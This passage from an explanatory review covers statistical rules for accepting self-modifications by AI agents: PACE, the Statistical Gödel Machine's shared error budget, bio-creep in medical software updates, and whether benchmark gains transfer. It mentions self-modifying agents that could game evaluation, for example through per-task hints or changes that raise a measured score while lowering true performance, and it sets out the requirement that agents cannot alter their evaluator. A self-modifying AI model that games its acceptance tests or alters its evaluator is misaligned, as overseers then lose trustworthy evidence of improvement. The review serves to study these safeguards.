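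This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20, however often the evaluator looks, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But a test that stops after a lucky streak exaggerates the size of the gain. A candidate accepted after eight straight wins seems never to break a task, though it may break many. PACE gives evidence that the candidate is better, but measuring how much better requires separate tasks.

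PACE's rule is much stricter than greedy acceptance. If a useless change alters the outcomes of 10 tasks at random, PACE accepts it only when the first eight are all wins, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Twenty such proposals would yield about 0.08 false acceptances on average, compared with 7.5 under greedy acceptance.

### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters as they solved GSM8K problems. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The acceptance rule reused the same 40 selection problems every round, and 120 separate problems served as an audit. An accepted edit counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on the audit problems.

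In the first setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the modifier could make one large real gain by removing it. The smallest model took no part because it could not solve the problems even without that instruction. In the second setting, no large gain was available, and the model's answers varied from run to run. The results are averages over five runs in the first setting and three in the second.

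| Setting and model | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: accepted per run | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No planted gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| No planted gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
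| No planted gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

When the test included a planted gain, PACE accepted that one real improvement in every run and nothing else. It also scored about 18% fewer problems than greedy acceptance because it could stop early. Its 20-point lead with the 3B model is uncertain because the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points across the five runs. When there was no planted gain, greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt without improving it. PACE accepted only two changes in nine runs, and both were apparently false improvements.

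The difference in the number of accepted changes is the clearest result. The exact shares of false acceptances are less certain, because 120 audit problems are too few to reliably detect a gain of one or two points. The harm from greedy acceptance is also uncertain. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss of 5.4 points in exploratory runs on Banking77, but it shrank to 0.6 points in a pre-registered repeat with eight runs, well within the range of chance.

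A conventional paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE with the planted gain, accepting one change per run and never a false one. The main advantage of PACE's betting score in that setting was therefore that it needed fewer evaluations. ZayxShawn also varied the acceptance threshold and the number of selection problems, and PACE detected the planted gain every time. But the planted gain was 57 points, which is easy to detect, so these results don't show that PACE would detect an improvement of ordinary size.

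A milder harmful instruction made the task harder. Removing it raised the 1.5B model's score by about 18 points. Greedy acceptance gained all 18 points, though 17% of the changes it kept were harmful. PACE kept no false changes but gained only 14 points on average.

### What a strict rule gives up

The lost 4 points reflect a general weakness of PACE's rule, which can reject real gains. Suppose a change alters the results of 10 of 40 tasks, with an 80% chance of fixing each one and a 20% chance of breaking it. On average it fixes eight tasks and breaks two, a gain of 15 percentage points. Greedy acceptance keeps this change 97% of the time. PACE keeps it only if it fixes all of the first eight altered tasks, which happens 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

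PACE can miss smaller gains because a win multiplies the score by 1.5 while a loss halves it. The score therefore tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the differing tasks. A change that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but PACE would accept it less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks. With smaller bets, which multiply the score by 1.2 or 0.8, such a change would eventually pass, typically after about 150 differing tasks. But a very good change would then need 17 straight wins to pass instead of eight.

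PACE's original experiments changed only prompts and used one family of small models. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested PACE with newer models and agents that could also change their memory, workflow and how they routed tasks. They used two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and the programming benchmark APPS, with 30 rounds and five runs in each setting. The gains below are in points on 300 test examples not used for selection.

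| Benchmark and model | Greedy: gain | PACE: gain | Greedy: share false | PACE: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 65% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 45% | 7% |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 35% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 37% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 41% | 0% |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 50% | 0% |

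PACE again made almost no false acceptances, but in four of the six settings it ended with a smaller gain than greedy acceptance. It accepted only 4% to 16% of the real improvements proposed, while greedy acceptance kept 38% to 60%. When real improvements are common and false ones do little damage, accepting both can lead to a better agent. But greedy acceptance was less stable, with agents losing an average of 5 points in their worst decline during a run, while those under PACE hardly ever got worse.

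Hu and Tang found that the benefit of a strict acceptance rule depends on the size of the test. In a replay of single decisions, each with a new set of 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the stricter rule, PACE, raised it by 0.02, mainly by accepting almost nothing. With 128 items, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 points per decision and PACE gained 0.43. A strict rule is therefore most useful when the evaluator can run only a few tasks, but a test that small can hardly detect a real improvement.

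The 5% guarantee assumes a fair test of a fixed candidate, so choosing the best of several candidates beforehand or letting results on the same tasks shape later proposals can undermine it. PACE reuses its 40 problems in every round, which ZayxShawn justifies by the experimental results, not by the theorem. The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. Over 100 useless proposals, it allows up to five false acceptances on average, so limiting false acceptances over the whole run requires an error budget shared by all the tests.

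## How can mistakes be limited over a long series of self-modifications?

If 40 useless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing their tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. To keep this chance below 5% over a whole run, the system has to make each test stricter.

### Sharing one error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which Wu and colleagues published in October 2025 and rewrote in September 2026, treats the 5% as a budget for the whole run. Every test of a candidate uses up part of it. One possible schedule limits the chance of a false acceptance in the k-th test to

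αₖ = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

Test k gets a share of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], so the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the shares are added, and the first k tests together use 0.05 × [1 − 1/(k + 1)]. This total stays below 5% no matter how many tests there are.

In a betting test like ZayxShawn's, the score must reach 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first candidate and 2,200 for the tenth. With PACE's bets, the tenth candidate would need 19 straight wins instead of eight.

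A system that knows it will run at most 40 tests can divide the budget differently. It can give every test the same share, or use a harmonic schedule, in which the shares shrink in proportion to 1/k:

| Test | Unlimited number of tests | 40 tests, equal shares | 40 tests, harmonic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 0.125% | 1.17% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 0.125% | 0.117% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 0.125% | 0.029% |

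The first schedule suits a run whose best changes come early. Equal shares are better if an important change may come late.

### The theorem and its conditions

SGM's theorem states that if the shares add up to at most δ, then

P(the system ever accepts a non-improving change) ≤ δ.

The evaluator fixes both agents before test k, so the candidate either is a true improvement or isn't. A false acceptance is possible only if it isn't, and in that case the test accepts it with a probability of at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier in the run. The chance of a false acceptance in test k is therefore at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false acceptance during the run is at most the sum of the αₖ, which is at most δ.

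This last step, called the union bound, also works for events that depend on each other. The modifier may therefore learn from every earlier result. But the evaluator has to follow strict rules:

- Before each test, it fixes both agents, the scoring method, the way it draws tasks, the statistical test and the share of the budget.
- It collects new results after fixing the candidate, so the candidate can't depend on which tasks come up.
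- Every test that it starts uses up its share, even if the candidate fails or a crash interrupts the test. Four candidates in one round need four shares or a valid joint test.
- The system adopts exactly the version that passed.
- The agent can't change the evaluator or its records.

If the system also keeps the same definition of utility throughout, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change is a true improvement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will accept any changes. It also doesn't show that adopting a change now is better than searching further, which the original Gödel machine had to prove.

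Wu and colleagues show that new results don't always require new tasks. The evaluator may draw tasks at random, with replacement, from the same fixed pool in every test, even if the modifier has already seen them all. The guarantee then covers only average performance on that pool. A modifier that writes a hint for each task may truly raise this average without improving performance on any other tasks.

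A system that relies on learning from limited data, without running a new test on each fixed candidate, needs a different safeguard. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that general learning guarantees still hold after self-modification only if there is a limit on the capacity (roughly, the flexibility) of all the models the agent could become.

The evaluator must also test the same quantity that the changes are meant to improve. Suppose a change raises the score by 0.1 on 60% of tasks and lowers it by 0.9 on the other 40%. The average change is −0.30. If the evaluator first caps every difference at 0.1 in either direction, the average becomes +0.02, and a valid test of the capped differences could approve a very harmful change.

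### One trained model or a way of training

Wu and colleagues distinguish between one trained model and a training procedure, and SGM needs different evidence for each. Suppose a system lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the resulting model classifies more images correctly. If the system will simply keep this model, a test on thousands of new images is enough to certify it.

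If the system will use the new learning rate every time it retrains, that test isn't enough, because another run with a different random start might turn out worse. Each observation must then be a pair of complete training runs, one with the old rate and one with the new.

Such evidence requires many training runs. In 25 pairs of runs on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured an average gain of 2.35 percentage points, but the reported lower confidence bound on the true gain was about −80 points. They labelled results like this as accepted changes in an earlier version of their figure, but no longer count them as certified in the rewritten paper.

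### How much evidence a test needs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of paired tests, in each of which both agents attempt the same task. To detect a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β at error level α, it is enough to run more than

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

pairs. For a 5-point gain, an 80% chance of detection and an error level of 5%, this gives about 7,200 pairs. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so the evaluator would have to draw each one about 14 times. Running both agents would take 14,400 attempts, or about $84,000 at DGM's price of nearly $6 per task.

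The requirement grows as the error budget shrinks:

| Test | Error level | Pairs for a 5-point gain | Pairs for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 5% | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| 1st under SGM | 2.5% | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| 10th under SGM | 0.045% | 13,100 | 3,300 |
| 100th under SGM | 0.0005% | 18,200 | 4,500 |

The number of pairs a test needs depends much more on the size of the gain than on the test's position in the run. Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs, while the hundredth test needs only a little over twice as many as the first.

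These numbers are conservative because the formula allows for the noisiest possible scores. In practice, two versions of an agent get the same result on most tasks. If they differ on 20% of tasks, a single test of a 5-point gain needs about 490 pairs and SGM's tenth test needs about 1,400, according to a standard approximation for paired pass-or-fail results. SWE-bench Verified has just enough tasks for the single test.

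An evaluator that can't afford more tasks loses the ability to detect improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a simulated candidate with a true gain of 0.10 and a limit of 512 observations. Each observation was either a win or a loss, so the candidate won 55% of the time. They also calculated the best result that any test could achieve under the same limits:

| Test | SGM's chance of detection | Highest possible chance |
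|---|---|---|
| A single test at 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st under SGM | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd under SGM | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th under SGM | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th under SGM | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the tenth attempt even the best one would detect this improvement only about 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried spreading the bets over several sizes, including very small ones that suit weak gains, but this lowered the chance of detection at the tenth attempt to 1.7%.

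### What the experiments found

The first experiment used a program that estimates integrals by dividing a curve into intervals. The program could change the number of intervals, and its utility was the share of 36 integrals that it estimated accurately enough. Each run had 40 rounds, with a quick screen on eight randomly drawn tasks in each round. One rule accepted every change that did better on the screen. The other rules used the screen only to decide which changes deserved a larger test. These are the averages over 2,000 runs with an error tolerance of 0.001:

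| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The false acceptances had all occurred in runs with at least one harmful change. SGM eliminated them but needed 8.9 times as many paired tests as the screen. Separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer paired tests than SGM. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, the screen made no false acceptances either. All three rules that could accept changes then reached the same utility, 61.0%, so SGM's extra tests brought no benefit.

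The shared budget did reduce false acceptances in a second experiment, which simulated a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes. Depending on the setting, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs with separate 5% tests had a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% of SGM runs. But nearly all the false acceptances that SGM avoided were of useless changes, which did no damage. With separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

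This also made SGM reject more improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.25, it accepted 5.0 helpful changes per run instead of 5.4. When the largest gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3, and the total improvement was about a quarter as large.

Separate 5% tests led to few mistakes over 40 rounds because the screen stopped about two thirds of the useless proposals and the betting test was much stricter in practice than its 5% limit. Each run contained about 12 useless proposals, and the results imply that each such proposal had roughly a 0.3% chance of acceptance. The shared budget would have been more useful with a less conservative test.

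In the third experiment, the system trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, it continued training with each of three learning rates and picked the model that did best on development images as the candidate. It then compared the candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the parent on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and SGM accepted the candidate. In the second round, the counts were 401 and 405, and SGM rejected the candidate, although it had gained 0.4 points on the development images.

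A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The accepted model had gained 12.0 points, and the refused one was only 0.04 points better than its parent. An ordinary 5% test would also have refused the second candidate, so this run shows that the procedure works but not that the shared budget helped. Each confirmation took about half a minute, and all the training took roughly four hours. None of the three experiments used a language-model agent, and running a coding agent on 25,000 tasks would be far more expensive.

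A language-model agent has used a similar final test, but without a budget for the whole run. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B that works on ALFWorld's household tasks and edits its own weights between work periods. It tests each edit against its previous version on practice tasks, then may run one confirmation on 256 reserved tasks. In four sessions it kept one edit, which reduced how often replies hit the length limit before reaching an action. Success on held-out tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. In the fourth session, an edit looked promising on the practice tasks, but the agent withdrew it because results on the reserved tasks didn't confirm the improvement.

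Fan and colleagues let an edit pass if it reduces the chosen fault by more than two standard errors and doesn't lower task completion by more than two standard errors. If as many outcomes change as in their held-out test, two standard errors on 256 tasks are about 6.5 points, so the confirmation would miss a true 3-point loss in completion about 86% of the time. Such losses could add up over a longer series of edits.

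### Gradual decline through approved updates

Biostatisticians already knew this problem, which they call bio-creep, from drug trials that only require a new drug to be not much worse than the current one. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a poor drug. The problem became relevant to software in 2019, when the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical machine-learning programs under rules agreed in advance.

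*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied such rules in simulations. The programs it considered detect a disease and are judged by sensitivity (the share of sick patients they identify) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 points.

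Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. In a simulation with such proposals, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% under a rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version.

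Comparing every update with the original program doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. The rule that compared updates only with the original approved some that lost much of the earlier progress, and both measures ended at 74.9%. Feng and colleagues proposed a rule that requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals. Their rule ended at 79.9% in this simulation and avoided most of the decline in the first simulation.

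SGM prevents bio-creep differently, by requiring each new version to be a true improvement over the current one. If B is better than A and C is better than B on the same measure, C must also be better than A. This works only with a single utility score. With two separate measures, the rule must define which losses are acceptable, and those losses can accumulate.

A permanent error budget leaves less and less for later tests, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues also faced this problem, so their main rule limits errors over a moving window of 15 time steps. Once a test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. The simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window, so the expected total over 150 steps could reach about two. The rule can be used indefinitely, but it no longer limits the total number of mistakes over the program's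 whole life.

Even this weaker control lowered performance. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation, compared with 77.1% for the rule that used only the latest version and 79.0% for approving everything. Feng and colleagues concluded that permanent error control requires large sacrifices in performance, and suggested that experts could review the program thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

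These guarantees hold only if patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the better version changed over time, the program ended at about 63% on both measures, while the original would have scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies this problem and notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution doesn't change.

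### When a change alters the tasks

A self-modification can itself cause such a shift. If a coding agent gets better at large rewrites, its users may start giving it more of them, so the old mix of tasks no longer represents its work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction for this to SGM. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and the acceptance rule computes

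corrected gain = lower bound on the average gain − ε × W.

W is the average distance the incumbent's scores would have to move to become the candidate's. The factor ε represents how strongly such a change is expected to affect future tasks. If the lower bound is 0.04, W is 0.06 and ε is 0.5, the corrected gain is 0.01.

The average measured gain can't exceed W, so the correction removes at least half of it when ε is 0.5 and all of it when ε is 1. The choice of ε largely determines whether the system can accept anything, but Sengupta acknowledges that no method of estimating ε during a run has its own guarantee. The rule also accepts corrected gains slightly below zero, within a set tolerance, whereas SGM requires strict improvement.

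Sengupta also corrected an easy mistake in dividing a budget. A schedule with shares of δ/[2k ln²(k + 1)] adds up to 1.69δ instead of δ, so a nominal 5% limit would really be about 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 fixes this. But even with a correct budget, the whole method has not been proved safe when changes affect later tasks.

In an experiment with GPT-5.5 on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the rule accepted no changes to the agent. That run solved 36 tasks, more than any other configuration, while a control run with all the algorithms off solved 29. Sengupta treats the difference as luck because the agent had kept its original scaffold. The full experiments omitted this rule because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other controllers combined.

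### When is safe progress possible?

A strict rule can stall progress for two reasons. Either the modifier rarely produces a good change, or the evaluator can't recognise one. Cai and colleagues separate the two. Let P be the chance that a proposal meets the requirements for improvement and for protecting solved tasks. Let P⁺ be the smaller chance that it meets them by a large enough margin to pass despite estimation error. If the modifier makes N independent proposals and all the estimates are reliable with a probability of at least 1 − β, then

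(1 − β) × [1 − (1 − P⁺)ᴺ] ≤ chance of adopting a qualifying change ≤ 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

Suppose 30% of proposals qualify (P), but only 1% do so by a large enough margin (P⁺). With four proposals and β = 0.05, the chance of adopting one that qualifies is between 3.7% and 76%. Making more proposals raises both limits, and running more tests narrows the gap between P⁺ and P.

In their DS-1000 experiment, about a third of the proposals seemed to qualify, but the rule accepted only two of 288. It rejected one good proposal whose estimated contribution from previously failed tasks was 0.146, well above the required 0.05. With only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound on that estimate was 0.038, which was too low for the rule to accept the proposal.

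If the total estimation error over the run stays within its budget, the gains guaranteed for each accepted change add up. But estimation error lowers the success rate above which the Two-Gate rule can't accept any further change. With an allowed average change of 0.05 on solved tasks, a combined error of 0.02 lowers this ceiling from about 95% to about 93%.

The rule that measures actual losses can go beyond this ceiling, but it requires more evaluation. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable method needs at least twice as many candidate runs when the remaining room for improvement halves. In the cases they construct, the number of runs known to be enough grows about fourfold for the same halving. They also construct a case in which the first accepted change is a real improvement but leaves the agent unable to produce any further change that qualifies. A statistical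 test of the agent's current performance would not detect this.

### Why acceptances may run out

Under some conditions, a system with a permanent error budget will accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever and never runs out of good proposals. Wu and colleagues prove this for systems whose tests can each provide only a limited amount of evidence. They measure evidence by how many times more likely a set of results is for the actual candidate than for one with no effect. If this ratio never exceeds a constant C, a test that accepts a candidate with no effect with probability αₖ can accept any other candidate with a probability of at most C × αₖ. Adding up all the tests gives

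expected total number of acceptances ≤ C × δ.

Suppose each test consists of ten observations that are either wins or losses. A candidate that always wins is certain to produce ten wins, while one with no effect does so with probability 1/1,024. The ratio between these probabilities can't exceed 1,024, so with an error budget of 5%, the system will accept at most about 51 changes on average over an infinite run. With 512 observations per test, the limit is 2⁵¹² × 0.05, which is too large to matter in practice.

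The proof works because the error shares have a finite total and C stays the same throughout the run. A falling chance of acceptance wouldn't be enough. If the chance in test k were 1/k, it would approach zero, but the expected number of acceptances would still grow without limit. The proof also assumes that each test stays within its error share when compared with a no-effect case, even if the actual candidate is good.

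The evaluator can avoid the limit and keep detecting gains of the same size by slowly enlarging its tests. The sample-size formula gives about 8,100 pairs for detecting a 5-point gain in the first test and 18,200 in the hundredth. The greater difficulty is that gains tend to shrink as the agent improves. Starting a new budget would also make changes easier to accept, but the original 5% limit would no longer cover the whole run.

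Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches a related result for rules that separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the error shares shrink in proportion to a power of k, as in SGM's schedule, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap, the expected number of accepted safe changes is finite. Schedules that shrink more slowly, such as Sengupta's, can avoid this limit because a single score in Scrivens's model can occasionally be extremely strong evidence.

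Scrivens also calculates a limit for long but finite runs, assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If a rule may accept only one unsafe change on average over a million decisions, it can accept at most about 87 safe ones. This limit depends on how much evidence each decision uses. With 25 times as many independent measurements per decision, the averages would be five standard deviations apart, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 600,000 safe changes.

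Scrivens instead proposes accepting only changes with a mathematical proof of safety, much as the Gödel machine required a proof of usefulness. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, such a rule accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, although for the full set of modified parameters the proof relied on estimated constants. A proof of safety does not show that a change is an improvement.

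*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that no amount of testing can remove: if candidates may be arbitrary programs, no acceptance rule that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the acceptance rule on itself, then fails at its task if the rule accepts it and succeeds if the rule rejects it. Even a rule that makes random decisions can't keep its error rate below a third for both good and bad candidates. SGM is consistent with this result because it doesn't guarantee that it will accept every improvement.

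A rule can meet both requirements if it considers a fixed number of candidates and judges them only by what they do within a time limit, because it can then run them all. But its decisions are correct only for the score measured within that limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every step raises this score and lowers the true one.

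## Do gains on the selection tasks carry over to other tasks?

A self-modification, like the hints for individual tasks mentioned earlier, can truly improve an agent on the selection tasks without helping it on any others. To measure how much of the gain carries over, an evaluator has to run both the starting agent and the final agent on held-out tasks.

### Other benchmarks and other models

Zhang and colleagues did this for DGM. They took the best agents from the SWE-bench and Polyglot runs, tested each on the other benchmark, and also replaced the language model. In this table, the models for the two cross-benchmark rows are inferred from the starting scores:

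| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
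| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved twice as much of Polyglot as the starting agent, and only four tasks fewer than the agent that evolved on Polyglot. This is plausible, since better tools for viewing and editing files should help in any programming language. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Polyglot agent solved nine more of 200 SWE-bench tasks than the starting agent, a gain of 4.5 points. If the two agents got different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error would be 3.2 points, so the gain could be luck. Most Polyglot tasks need changes to a single file, so evolving on them does little to select for agents that can navigate a large project.

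The SWE-bench agent also beat the starting agent with two other models, by 40.5 points with one and 10 with the other. The Polyglot agent's gain shrank to about three tasks out of 225 when the model changed. Zhang and colleagues also cite the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but differences this small are no evidence of transfer. With the starting agent, both Claude models solved more than twice as many Polyglot tasks as o3-mini, so the Polyglot run may have mostly fixed a problem that o3-mini had with that agent.

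That possibility also weakens the best cross-benchmark result. The rise from 14.2% to 28.9% was measured with o3-mini, which had a low starting score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the SWE-bench run, the starting agent already solved 32.0% of Polyglot, and the SWE-bench agent might have improved on that by much less.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent that had evolved on all of them. So gains from a narrow set of selection tasks can carry over to other tasks.

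The clearest transfer to a new field comes from agents that do machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent whose job is to improve other programs. To guard against narrow improvements, the researchers took the selection tasks from three fields and used scores on data the agent couldn't see while it worked to decide which rewrites to keep. Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

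Srikanth and colleagues then tested two of the accepted versions on four other benchmarks. Both beat the starting agent on all four, and the final version matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. One of the benchmarks was a single task, improving a physics-based weather model, and the selection tasks included no problems of this kind. Both versions did impressively on it, finding essentially the same successful changes to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the starting agent came close at most once.

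Gains also don't carry over evenly. The version from step 85 had a higher selection score than the one from step 47, but the earlier version did better on the weather task and on a machine-learning benchmark. The last accepted changes may have improved performance on some kinds of work and hurt performance on others.

Other systems show smaller or less even transfer. *SelfSearch* (2026) ran four evolved agents on models that were not used in the search, and the agents scored about 2 to 4 points higher than the starting agent on SWE-bench Verified. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested evolved scaffolds on unfamiliar benchmarks and found "positive but selective transfer". Transfer was strongest when the selection tasks were long and required many tool calls, perhaps because such tasks use more of the scaffold.

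### New tasks of the same kind

Transfer should be easier when the new tasks resemble the old ones. Wang and colleagues took the best agent from HGM's long run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and tested it on SWE-bench Lite. Both benchmarks are subsets of the original SWE-bench, and 93 of the 300 Lite tasks also appear in Verified. On the other 207, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the evolved agent 40.1%.

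The gain was 8.2 points on the selection tasks and 5.3 points, or 11 tasks, on the unseen ones, so about two thirds of it carried over. If the agents' results differed on a fifth of the unseen tasks, the standard error of the 5.3-point gain would be 3.1 points. This suggests that the transfer is real, but its size is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues report that the evolved agent solved 48.8% of the unseen tasks with the stronger model GPT-5. They give no GPT-5 score for the starting agent, so it's unclear how much of this comes from the scaffold.

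*HarnessBank* (2026) provides more systematic evidence of this kind. For each benchmark, the system chose its best agent on training tasks and then scored it once on separate test tasks. Six gains on the test tasks were statistically significant. Two were larger than the corresponding training gains, three were 86% to 92% as large, and one was 65% as large. The 65% figure came from the benchmark with the largest training gain, 21 points. We would expect this if unusually large gains contain more luck, though *HarnessBank* warns against reading much into ratios of two noisy numbers.

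Whether gains carry over also seems to depend on how the agent is modified. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared sixteen lineages on customer-service tasks in banking and on command-line tasks. Seven of the eight lineages whose method centred on implementation became more reliable on tasks not used for feedback, compared with three of the eight whose method centred on reflection. Within the reflection group, most lineages in which the system could edit the agent's source code improved, and all those in which it could change only the outer layer got worse.

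A high score after optimisation doesn't distinguish these cases. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) therefore optimises an agent on one set of tasks and then introduces a second set. The prompt optimiser GEPA made strong gains on the first set, but its changes helped little or did harm on the second.

An agent can also run out of things to learn from a fixed benchmark. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) studied agents that write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The two agents with the highest scores on a fixed benchmark solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the held-out problems, compared with 12.7% for the starting agent, so they had learned much that applied beyond the benchmark. But they had mastered the benchmark early, and after that the system kept changing its code around the same few solutions.

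### A large gain that stayed on one benchmark

In November 2026, Ren and colleagues published the strongest evidence against transfer, a comparison of DGM and HGM on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Each run of either system used about 800 task evaluations. They then tested the final agents, without further changes, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. The comparison also included their own system, ELITE, which used no task results during its search. For each model, all the systems started from the same agent.

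| Model and system | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, starting agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, DGM | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
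| Qwen-3.7-Plus, HGM | 48.3% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE | 45.6% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

With DeepSeek, DGM gained 26.7 points on Pro and HGM gained 28.3, but neither system's score changed by more than 1.3 points on the other two benchmarks. These figures are averages over three complete runs of each system, and the runs gave similar results. DGM's agents scored 64%, 64% and 62% on Verified, and HGM's scored 68%, 62% and 66%.

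With Qwen, some of the gain carried over. Both systems gained 6 points on Verified, and HGM gained 8 on Polyglot, where DGM gained nothing. But each result comes from a single run, and each gain amounts to only three or four tasks.

For DGM and HGM, the Pro scores come from the same 60 tasks that guided the search, so they partly reflect luck in choosing the best of many agents. But luck and adaptation to those tasks probably explain only part of the gains, because ELITE gained 25.6 points on Pro with DeepSeek without using any Pro results. Many of the changes that DGM and HGM selected may therefore also help on other Pro tasks. Ren and colleagues didn't test the final agents on a second set of Pro tasks, which would have shown how many do.

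Even for ELITE, the gain was much larger on Pro than on Verified (9.3 points) or Polyglot (5.3 points). Adaptation to the selection tasks can't explain this difference, so this starting agent must have had more room to improve on Pro.

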